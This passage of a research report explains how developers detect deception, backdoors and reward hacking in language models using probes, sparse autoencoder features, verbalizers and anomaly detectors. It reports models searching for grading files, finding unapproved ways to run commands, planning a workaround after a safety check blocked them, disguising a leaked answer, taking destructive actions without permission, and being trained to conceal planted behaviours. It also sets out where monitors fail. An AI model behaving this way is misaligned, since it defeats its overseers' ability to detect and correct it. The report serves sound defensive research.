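Deception probes have the same problem, though it is less obvious. Von Klinski and colleagues collected false statements by having models play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and true statements by asking the ordinary assistant the same questions. Most of the eight published probes separated the true statements from the false ones reasonably well. But the two sets came after different system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt.

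The researchers then placed both answers after the character's prompt. In another test, they made the true answer break an instruction. For instance, the model had to put the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the two answers were "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. A score near 0 means the probe almost always ranked false answers above true ones.

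| Examples used to build the probe | Different prompts | Same prompt | True answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same facts, honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

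The "helpful AI" probe uses the method that had separated the sleeper agents' prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%, but it was of little use here. The probe built from replies to the same prompt could not learn the prompt as a shortcut, and its score barely changed when the prompts became identical. But in its training data, the true replies repeated what the system prompt said, which may be why it failed when answering truthfully meant disobeying.

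The new probe is an ordinary logistic regression. Its training data includes added questions on which the system prompt required the wrong answer, so the model could not be both truthful and obedient. The perfect score in the last column is expected, because the added questions were designed for that problem. The 0.976 is better evidence, because the training data contained no such characters. Other shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

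### Sparse autoencoder features as ready-made signatures

A sparse autoencoder might spare developers some of this work, because it supplies thousands of candidate directions in advance. It approximates each activation vector x as a constant plus a weighted sum of learned directions:

x̂ = b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

Here dⱼ is the direction for feature j, and hⱼ ≥ 0 is how strongly that feature is active. A common training method minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + …). The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second pushes most features to zero on any one input. A developer looking for a known mechanism can check which features are active when the mechanism is active and use one of them as a signature.

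For concepts that a developer can already label, probes on sparse autoencoder features have not improved on ordinary probes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared the two in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using 113 classification tasks and Gemma 2 9B. They chose the best method for each task on validation data, first from a set of ordinary methods and then from the same set plus the feature probes. The feature probes were best on 14 tasks, but average performance on the test data fell slightly when they were available. The feature probes gave no consistent advantage when examples were scarce or labels were wrong, and they often did worse than logistic regression when the test inputs differed from the training inputs.

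Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that an autoencoder's reconstruction gives a classifier less information than the original activations do. They argue that autoencoders are more useful for finding concepts that nobody has specified in advance. If so, autoencoders fit best before the first of the six steps, when a developer is still trying to identify the dangerous mechanism.

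The TrojAI researchers tested whether an autoencoder would find a backdoor by itself. They used two small question-answering models, one clean and one with a backdoor that made it answer "playfully" whenever that word appeared in the text. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on each of the 12 layers, then ran Wikipedia passages through both models. Some passages contained "playfully", some contained "talkative" as a false trigger, and the rest were a random sample.

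The researchers recorded features only on neutral words, such as a year or the name of a city, to avoid measuring differences in subject matter. They measured the overlap between two sets of active features by dividing the number of features in both sets by the number in either. If the backdoor had a feature of its own, the trigger should have reduced this overlap more in the backdoored model than in the clean one, and in several layers it did. But the overlap also fell for harmless comparisons, including the false trigger, so the researchers could not conclude that the autoencoders had learned a backdoor feature.

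This null result comes from one backdoor in one small model, and the backdoor may have left no trace on words like "2024". The researchers suggested using more knowledge of the backdoor when training future autoencoders. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach with Gaperon, a family of English-French models that switch from English to French or German after a three-word trigger. They trained some autoencoders on ordinary text in which about 0.02% of examples contained a trigger, and others on text in which about 1% did.

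To choose features, they compared three kinds of text: prompts that ended with the trigger, ordinary requests for a translation, and a sample of the models' training text. The translation requests helped to exclude features that merely represented French or German. The researchers ranked features by F1, which combines precision (the share of a feature's activations that occurred on triggers) with recall (the share of triggers on which it was active):

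F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the autoencoders trained on extra triggers had features with an F1 of 1.0 or very close to it. But the comparison texts did not include a false trigger, so a feature could have reached that score by responding to the phrase. Antoun and colleagues therefore tested whether the features controlled the behaviour. They set the chosen features to zero on triggered prompts, which should prevent the switch if the features cause it. They also added a feature's direction to the activations on prompts without a trigger, which should produce the switch.

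The results depended on where in the model the autoencoder was applied. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Features from both parts could detect the French trigger perfectly, but removing them lowered the rate of switching to French by at most 2 percentage points, and adding them produced French no more than 2% of the time. In the residual stream, removing the chosen features cut the rate of French from 82% to 3%, and adding one of them produced French on 89% of ordinary prompts. Removing German features cut the rate of German from 92% to zero, but adding them never produced German.

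All of these features would have caught these triggers, since a detector doesn't have to control the behaviour it detects. The difference between them matters when the trigger changes, because a feature that only recognises one phrase will probably miss another. The best feature in the model's last layer had the opposite problem. It was active on 95% of French triggers, but only 19% of its activations were on triggers. It mostly promoted common French words, so it seems to have tracked the language of the output and would set off many false alarms.

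Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text without triggers, to imitate an audit by someone who doesn't know the trigger phrase. In layer 15, the best features still had F1 scores of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. But the researchers found those features among tens of thousands by using prompts that contained the trigger, which a real auditor would not have.

### Moving to a new situation

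The most serious weakness of probes is that they often fail on new forms of the same danger, even in the model they were trained on. Yoo and Skapars (2026) studied this in Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller Llama model, in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained a logistic regression probe (λ = 10) in layer 15 on role-play scenarios involving deception. They then tested it on two sets of replies about insider trading, called Report and Confirm, and on a set about sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test).

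The probe's AUROC was 0.874 on Confirm, 0.706 on Report and 0.606 on sandbagging, the last not far above chance. The activations contained the information it needed. Probes trained on the test situations themselves, using only the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most, reached 0.950, 0.936 and 0.869. The role-play probe had therefore learned a direction that worked for role-play but less well elsewhere.

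These 100 directions are called principal components, and the researchers tested whether a probe would transfer better using only some of them. They first selected components one at a time, keeping whichever most improved the score on labelled examples from the new situation. They still trained the probe's weights only on role-play. Using 8 to 15 components raised the AUROC to about 0.93 on Report and 0.83 on sandbagging. A developer could not use this method for an unknown situation, because it requires labelled examples of that situation, but it shows how much a good selection could improve transfer.

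Yoo and Skapars also tried a method that needs no such examples. They gave a language model the role-play texts that scored highest and lowest on each component, and it described the contrast and rated how likely that contrast was to apply elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars then trained a new probe on the 19 components that received the top score in two separate runs. On Report, the AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881, which closed 78% of the gap to the best selection's 0.929. On sandbagging, it rose only from 0.606 to 0.662, which closed 25% of the corresponding gap. On Confirm, there was little room for improvement.

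The method helped least with sandbagging, the case for which the developer most needed it, because sandbagging differed most from the role-play scenarios. A probe restricted to the components that the original probe had weighted most heavily transferred about as badly as the original.

Other researchers have tried to find better directions by varying the examples. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that probes transfer better between datasets when they use the main directions along which a model's activations differ between the characters it plays. Al Zami and colleagues extended this idea to larger models by subtracting the average activations for honest characters from those for deceptive ones. In three of four models, the resulting direction in the middle layer ranked lies better than probes trained on a single dataset.

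It did so partly by following the wording of the reply. On Llama 3.3 70B, when lies and honest denials both read "I do not know the answer", the direction did no better than random directions could. The researchers built a second direction by placing the same denial after questions the model could answer and after questions nobody could answer. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials clearly in two models and narrowly in a third. But at thresholds that flagged 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors they compared caught half of the lies in any model.

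Probes generalize even less well from lies a model tells on instruction to lies it has learned in training. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and built new probes for each model from examples of prompted lying. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Chance is 0.5. The Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained ones. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, but its threshold no longer separated them.

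A developer can also build a separate detector for each kind of deception instead of one general detector. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* compared these approaches on ten datasets. The standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single replacement reached 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. The researchers chose these probes after seeing the test results, so 0.797 is an upper limit. However, their experiments on synthetic data suggest that specialised probes can do well when the developer knows in advance what kind of deception to expect.

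## Signature libraries in use on frontier models

Google and Anthropic have described signature detectors they run on their own frontier models. Google uses probes to look for users who want help with cyberattacks. Anthropic has used a library of sparse autoencoder features to search records of a model's training for bad behaviour by the model itself.

### Google's probes for cyber misuse

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, published in January 2026, describes research that helped Google put misuse probes into the public versions of its Gemini models. The researchers trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise prompts that ask for help with a cyberattack. These prompts are easier to detect than deception in one respect, because an expert can usually label a prompt by reading it. But a request to attack a server can look much like a request to defend one, and both resemble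 ordinary programming questions.

A developer can also use a language model for this, by giving it each prompt and asking whether the prompt is harmful. When the classifier is as large as the model it protects, this can double the cost of the service. A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier, because it reads activations that Gemini has already computed.

The researchers set the probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of its error rates on validation data. False alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions 2. They chose these weights because attacks are very rare in real use.

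The table compares Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier with the probe the researchers selected and with a simple linear probe.

| Error | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe | Simple linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Harmless cybersecurity questions flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
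| Attacks in long prompts missed | 6.1% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 13.5% | 26.3% | 63.3% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 20.7% | 42.5% | 47.6% |
| Weighted error | 2.04% | 2.64% | 6.18% |

Overall, the selected probe did slightly worse than Flash but better than Flash Lite, a smaller Gemini model, which had a weighted error of 3.71%.

The simple probe failed on long prompts because it averaged its score over every token. Suppose each attack token scores 5 and every other token scores 0. If a 900,000-token prompt contains a 90-token attack, the average is 0.0005, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Using the highest-scoring token instead would avoid this dilution, but a long harmless prompt has hundreds of thousands of tokens, any of which could score high by accident. One probe that relied on the highest-scoring tokens flagged 82% of the long harmless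 prompts.

The selected probe takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest. The researchers trained it only on short prompts, but it also worked on long ones. Training another probe on long prompts cost 22 times as much and reduced the weighted error only to 2.38%.

Other differences between training and use were harder to overcome. The selected probe missed a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns, although its training data included such conversations. It missed even more of the attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories, which its training data did not include. Flash did better on both kinds of attack. No classifier was best on every kind of data, so a developer who tested on only one kind could easily choose the wrong probe.

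Combining the two methods gave the best results. The probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to a language model, Flash. When Flash judged about 8% of the prompts, the weighted error was lower than for either classifier alone, although the margins of error were wide.

Developers may also accept more false alarms for a time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company temporarily chose a wider safety margin against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) while it worked to reduce its classifiers' false-positive rate.

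### Anthropic's library of features

Anthropic has applied signatures to a different problem, the behaviour that a model learns during reinforcement learning. This training strengthens whatever led the model to score well on its tasks. If cheating scores well, the model may learn to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. A developer can't read every transcript, so it needs a way to pick out the ones that people should look at.

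Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published that April, describes a procedure with six steps:

1. Anthropic specified a list of concepts, including reward hacking, unsafe behaviour, deception, awareness of being tested, and distress.
2. An automated system produced pairs of contrasting texts and used them to find features that matched each concept, in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.
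3. Anthropic periodically sampled transcripts from training and recorded each feature's highest activation on each transcript.
4. It flagged a transcript if this activation was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set.
5. A system based on Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those with an uninteresting explanation. For example, a deception feature may become active because the model is reading about deception or writing dialogue for a deceitful character.
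6. People reviewed the most concerning groups that remained.

The threshold in step 4 selects extreme cases, even if none of them is dangerous. Each feature will flag about 1% of transcripts that resemble the calibration set. If a library had 50 features that varied independently, about 40% of ordinary transcripts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) would trigger at least one. Related features tend to be active together, so the real share would be lower, but the example shows why Anthropic needed an automated filter before human review.

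The system flagged one transcript in which the model searched for files revealing how its work would be graded. A feature for "strategic manipulation" became active during the search. In another, the model lacked the tools for a task and found an unapproved way to run commands, while features for stealthy investigation and bypassing security were active.

A third transcript revealed a bug in the training task, which required the model to delete some files but gave it no tool for deleting them. The model emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt over moral wrongdoing became active as it considered this plan. The solution was valid, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represented internally as moral ones, and that this habit could spread to other situations.

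These case studies show that the features revealed problems Anthropic considered worth fixing, but Anthropic did not estimate how many worrying transcripts the system missed. The company sometimes corrected training problems that the monitoring revealed, but it never used the features' activations directly as a training signal, which could have taught the model to avoid activating them.

Anthropic had already monitored features in November 2025, when it followed up isolated cases of deception by omission in Claude Opus 4.5. It first ran such monitoring at this scale on Mythos Preview, and it used the same procedure on a later model, Claude Opus 4.7. White-box analysis, Anthropic's term for studying a model's internals, has remained part of its assessments. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which reviews the November 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, includes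 a section on it.

### How a reviewer reads an alarm

An alarm shows the reviewer which feature was active and at which words of the transcript. The feature's name is somebody's interpretation, so the reviewer also needs to see the texts that activate the feature most strongly and the output words it makes more likely. The reviewer can then judge whether the name fits and whether the model was doing what the name describes or only processing text about it.

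The timing of an alarm can help show which parts of a model's behavior were accidental. In one session, an early version of Mythos Preview had instructions not to read certain records, which contained the answer to its task. It ran too broad a search, and the answer appeared in the results. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggested to Anthropic that this part was an accident. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. When the model then widened its margin of error to make the answer look less suspicious, features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active.

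But an active feature doesn't show how the model interpreted its own action. In another session, an automated safety check stopped the model from adding a dangerous setting to a program. The model agreed that the check was right, then planned a workaround in which the user would add the setting later. As it wrote this plan, features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active, although the text mentioned none of them.

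Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the model circumventing a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. A second tool, which describes activations in words, had indicated that the model considered its workaround legitimate. From the features alone, a reviewer might have concluded that the model knew it was doing something wrong. The developer would want to know about the workaround either way, but poor judgment and deceit may need different remedies.

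Strong activation may accompany caution. Anthropic took a session in which the model had searched for login credentials it was not supposed to have, and changed the strength of a feature for "unsafe and risky code". Weakening the feature led the model to pursue the task by ordinary means, while strengthening it often made the model refuse to continue. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and its bad connotations, and that at high strength the connotations trigger a refusal. If so, a reviewer cannot infer from a strong activation that the model took the risky action.

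### Who chooses the watched concepts

The developer decides what to watch for. At Google, cybersecurity experts labelled many of the prompts, so their judgment determined what counted as an attack. Anthropic's staff specified the initial concepts and added features they noticed while investigating particular transcripts. Their library therefore grew partly as people found new problems, like an antivirus company's.

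If a concept is missing from the list, its features can be highly active without raising an alarm. The developer may still catch the behaviour if it also activates a feature that is on the list. Adding the concept to the list may not be enough, because the autoencoder may have no feature for it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) lists unpredictable gaps of this kind among the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders.

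The people who write the list may also guess wrongly about which concepts accompany a danger. Anthropic studied sessions in which Mythos Preview had taken destructive actions without permission, such as deleting files. The researchers cut each transcript off just before the action and had the model continue it many times. In some runs, they added a vector for an emotion, derived from stories about characters who felt it, to the model's activations.

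Adding vectors for calm emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed", made destructive actions more common, while adding vectors for frustration or paranoia made them less common, apparently because the model stopped to deliberate more often. Without any intervention, destructive actions also tended to follow higher activation of the positive emotions and lower activation of the negative ones. Anthropic found this somewhat unexpected, and someone listing warning signs would probably have chosen frustration over calm.

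### Activation verbalizers

An activation verbalizer describes an activation in ordinary language, so it doesn't need a list of concepts. Researchers make one by training a copy of the language model under study to take a single activation vector as input and write a few short paragraphs about it. Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the researchers have to score the verbalizer's answers indirectly.

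Fraser-Taliente and colleagues solved this problem with a second copy of the model, the reconstructor, which reads the description and tries to recover the original vector. If h is the original vector and ĥ is the reconstruction, training tries to minimise

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The verbalizer gets a higher reward when its description leads to a better reconstruction, so it learns to include information that distinguishes one activation from another. The researchers measured success by the fraction of variance explained:

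FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The verbalizers in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the description to be readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. The researchers therefore first trained both on summaries of text written by another Claude model, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point.

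Verbalizers helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian, and the descriptions of its activations repeatedly referred to Russian as the user's real first language, starting well before the model wrote any Russian. These descriptions led researchers to training data that paired prompts translated into English with responses still in the original language. The builders of a library for detecting deception and reward hacking would have had no reason to include a feature for the user's native language.

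The main weakness of verbalizers is that they make things up. For instance, a verbalizer given a text about a dynasty may name a king the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes in the descriptions and check important conclusions by other methods.

One such check was to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changed to match. In one test, Opus 4.6 was given the first line of a rhyming couplet to complete, and the verbalizer's description suggested that the model planned to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to fit "mouse", used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a direction, and added it to the model's activations. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time, so the description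 had captured, though imperfectly, something that influenced the output.

Verbalizers also take far more compute than features, since a whole language model has to write several sentences about a single token's activation. It therefore makes sense to use features to screen many transcripts and verbalizers to investigate a few. Somebody must still decide which of the verbalizer's descriptions are worrying, but they can do so after seeing what the model represented.

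### Testing tools on hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often these tools find a behaviour that the auditor has no description of, which case studies can't show. They planted 14 behaviours across 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Some were easy to observe, such as constant flattery. Others appeared only in certain contexts. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treated other users normally.

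To plant each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 synthetic documents that described the model as having it. The models often revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further to conceal it. Some were trained on examples of answers that did not reveal the behaviour. Others were also trained on answers that did reveal it, marked as bad, which made them better at concealing it. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two planting methods and two kinds of concealment training.

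An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then investigated each one. The agent could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most tests it had one other tool. It then made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any was right. They repeated each investigation 16 times.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
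| Many automatically written texts for the model to complete | 58.0% |
| Many automatically written prompts that made the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Many automatically written openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Results of a standard set of test scenarios | 30.9% |
| A vector that pushed the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used an auxiliary model to write many varied prompts and did not use the tested model's activations. Without the auxiliary model, the same methods did no better than chat alone. Sparse autoencoder features gave little benefit overall. The agent received the features most active on 50 general prompts instead of an alarm for particular concepts, so this did not test a signature library.

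The value of tools that use activations depended on how the researchers had trained the models. The next table shows how the average success rate of five such tools differed from that of chat alone.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Concealment learned from good answers | Confessions also marked as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | 6.7 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations demonstrating it | within 1 point | 3.8 points lower |

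Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training, and no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points there. A developer who tested a tool only on the easiest models would therefore greatly overestimate how well it works.

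Features did help in some cases. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when the conversation turned to specific laws. In the easiest group, the agent found it in one of 16 investigations with chat alone and in eight with features, because regulation-related features led it to ask the right questions. Another model cheated on programming tests. Its features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked only general questions and missed the cheating.

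The standard test scenarios provide some evidence about what happens when a list is too narrow. They came from Petri, an automated auditing program, and mostly concerned opportunities for serious sabotage. Using their results, the agent identified the habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 investigations, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it identified a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60 using chat alone.

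Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, even though the narrow list didn't limit what they could ask. Half of them used some of their questions on ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. A developer with a signature library could make the same mistake by treating a lack of alarms as a reason to investigate less.

Success rates may be lower for behaviour that arises naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training like theirs changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's activations, whereas ordinary training may spread a behaviour more widely.

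## How anomaly detection learns what is normal from trusted inputs

To work without a list of dangers, mechanistic anomaly detection needs a way to decide whether the model handles a new input the same way it handled the trusted ones.

### The formal problem

Paul Christiano stated the problem in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 essay, which describes joint work with Mark Xu. Let f(x) be a number that describes the model's output on input x, such as how strongly the model predicts that a diamond will appear on camera. On the trusted set D, f(x) varies around its average, E[f]. Given a new input x*, the developer wants to know how much of the difference

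f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation on D, and how much comes from something new.

In one of the essay's examples, a language model writes a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong. The model may have written the wrong answer because it never learned the right one, or because it had learned it but predicted that the character wouldn't know it. If the trusted set contains only stories where the model hadn't learned the answer, a good detector should flag a story where it had, even if the two read the same.

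An unusual input need not involve a new mechanism. Xu gave Filan (2023) the example of a model that has learned to add and then receives two numbers larger than any it saw in training. If the model adds them by the same method as before, the detector should not flag the input. Xu also imagined an AI journalist covering an attempted coup for the first time. A detector should not flag the journalist for describing what its cameras show, as it always has, but should flag it if it starts making things up.

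These examples rely on an intuitive sense of "the same method". Christiano wanted to define this through formal explanations of a model's behaviour, but said that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) did not yet have an adequate notion of an explanation. Working detectors therefore measure something simpler, usually whether the activations look normal.

### Mahalanobis distance

The standard activation method is a more careful version of the squared distance in the toy case. The developer runs the model on the trusted set and records the activations at one layer. From these, the developer computes the mean vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together. The score of a new activation vector x is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

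M(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

If the activations vary independently, this is the toy case's sum with each term divided by that activation's variance. Suppose the variance is 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. A shift of 10 along the first axis scores 10²/100 = 1, while a shift of 5 along the second scores 5²/1 = 25. The first shift is longer but scores lower because trusted inputs often vary that much along the first axis and almost never vary by 5 along the second.

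The formula also accounts for activations that usually rise and fall together. Suppose two activations each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The point (2, 2) scores about 4, because it follows the usual pattern. The point (2, −2) scores 80, although each of its coordinates is just as far from the mean.

A real layer has thousands of dimensions, and the trusted set may have fewer examples than that. The trusted activations then don't vary in some directions, so Σ has no inverse and the formula can't be used. Researchers instead measure distance only along the directions in which the trusted activations vary most, or blend Σ with a simpler matrix. They often compute the distance at several layers and combine the scores.

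### Tests on quirky models

The research group EleutherAI tested anomaly detectors on "quirky" language models, which it had trained to answer questions in two ways. A model answered as accurately as it could when the prompt began with the name Alice, and followed an unreliable rule when it began with Bob. In one arithmetic task, the rule adds one to the first digit of every sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. Unreliable rules sometimes give the right answer, so the output alone doesn't always show which method the model used.

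The detector learned what was normal from Alice's answers to easy questions. It then had to pick out Bob's answers from a mixture of Alice's and Bob's answers to hard questions. A good detector therefore had to flag the change in mechanism without flagging the harmless increase in difficulty.

In December 2023, EleutherAI reported an average AUROC of 0.95 across the tasks and nearly 0.99 on those where the model had learned Bob's rule well. However, the name Bob never appeared in the trusted set, so a detector could succeed just by detecting that name. EleutherAI then replaced the two names with a group of Alice-like names and a group of Bob-like names, and tested the detectors on names that were absent from the trusted set. On Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, the best detector that used only the trusted set was Mahalanobis distance on activations, with an average AUROC of 0.87.

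Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, extended these tests to Llama 3.1 8B and found that no detector worked across all models and tasks. Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. The table shows the detectors' average AUROC on each task and the AUROC of the best detector.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
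|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.957 | no quirk learned | no quirk learned |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.642 | no quirk learned | no quirk learned |

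On three tasks, including two in the table, Llama did not learn to treat the two groups of names differently, so there was no anomaly to find. The detectors' overall average on Llama appears to include these tasks, which would make it understate how well they work. But Llama did learn different behaviour for the city populations and sentiment tasks, and the detectors still did poorly on both.

By accident, the correct answer to the science questions was "true" for more than 99% of the easy ones and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones, so Alice's answers changed almost completely between the trusted set and the test. The population questions had a similar reversal, but detectors handled it on Mistral. EleutherAI's plots of Mistral's middle layer suggest that this was because the change of mechanism affected the activations more than the harmless change in difficulty did. The activations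 varied most along a direction that separated Bob's answers from Alice's, and next most along one that separated hard questions from easy ones.

Trying a different detector often made little difference. Johnston and colleagues compared Mahalanobis distance with a detector that counts sparse autoencoder features never active on the trusted set. The two detectors' AUROCs had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers, so they did well and poorly on the same ones. Detectors based on attribution patching gave more distinct results. Attribution patching estimates how much the model's answer would change if the researchers replaced one component's output with another value, such as its average. On the sentence-implication task, one such detector reached an AUROC of 0.957 on Mistral, while Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.549 across layers. But simply combining the two kinds of information did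 not improve the overall results.

Detectors did better when they could also examine the whole batch of unlabeled test inputs before scoring any of them, and the best average AUROC rose to 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. The detector looked for directions in which the test activations varied much more than the trusted ones. Bob's answers all come from one rule, so they tend to shift the activations in the same direction. EleutherAI pointed out that the improvement might disappear if every anomaly were of a new type. A developer who must stop the first dangerous action also can't use this method, because the batch doesn't exist yet.

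Johnston and colleagues concluded that such detectors might be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses would probably require better detectors and tests. They also noted that the detectors did worse on Llama, the more capable model, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

### Functional attribution

Activation-based detectors can fail when two mechanisms produce similar activations. Keenan and colleagues instead test whether the model's answer to a new input depends on the same weights as its answers to trusted inputs. An image classifier might recognise airplanes partly by their wings. If a small change to the weights makes it worse at recognising wings, it will become less confident about most pictures of airplanes. But its confidence may hardly change for a picture that it calls an airplane because of a backdoor trigger.

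Their method, functional attribution, has six steps:

1. Divide the trusted data into a sampling set, which guides the changes to the weights, and a reference set, which defines normal behaviour.
2. Record the model's answer to the new input and to each reference example.
3. Change the model's weights slightly, many times over.
4. After each change, calculate the loss for each recorded answer, which is higher the less probable the changed model considers that answer.
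5. Calculate the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each reference example.
6. Average these correlations and flag the new input if the average is low.

If z₁, …, zₙ are the reference examples, ŷ is the model's original answer to the new input x, and w stands for the changing weights, the score is

S(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ Corr[ℓ(zᵢ; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)]

Suppose that after four changes to the weights, a reference example has losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. A new input has losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, which rise and fall with the reference example's losses, so the correlation is 1. Another input, with losses of 0.1, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, has a correlation of 0 with the reference example. Keenan and colleagues use correlation instead of covariance because the losses of backdoored inputs tend to vary more widely, and this variation could dominate the result if they used covariance.

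The changes to the weights are partly random, but they keep the model close to its normal behaviour. Each step has the form

w → w − (ε/2)[c∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √ε η

Here w* is the original set of weights, η is random noise, and ε sets the step size. The term c∇L(w) moves the weights in a direction that improves performance on the sampling set, and γ(w − w*) pulls them back towards their original values. Statisticians call this procedure stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics.

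### Why a hidden mechanism should stand out

Keenan and colleagues explain the method's success by distinguishing sharp and flat directions in which the model's weights can change. Even a small change in a sharp direction damages performance on trusted inputs, while a small change in a flat direction makes little difference. Installing a hidden mechanism that relied on sharp directions would therefore damage the model's ordinary performance, which routine testing would probably reveal. So a hidden mechanism should rely mostly on flat directions.

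The covariance between the losses of two inputs is approximately

Cov ≈ Σᵢ gᵢhᵢ / (βλᵢ + γ)

where gᵢ and hᵢ are the slopes of the two losses in direction i, λᵢ is the curvature of the trusted loss in that direction, and β and γ are settings of the sampling procedure. Suppose one input's loss changes only in sharp directions and the other's only in flat ones. Then in every direction either gᵢ or hᵢ is zero, so the covariance is zero.

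Real mechanisms overlap more than this. One test of the argument used a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough to calculate every direction. With the directions ranked from sharpest to flattest, it took the first 208 to account for 90% of the squared slopes for normal images and the first 1,605 for backdoored images, so the backdoor did rely more on flat directions. The theory also gives a number that must exceed 1 for detection to work, and in this network it was 1.15, a small margin. Nobody has made the same check on a large model.

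The argument fits a planted backdoor well, because the attacker wants to leave ordinary performance intact. It applies less clearly to a model that uses its ordinary skills for a bad purpose. If a model deceived users with the same knowledge and persuasive writing that make it useful, its harmful answers would depend on many of the same weights as its normal ones.

### Results and costs of functional attribution

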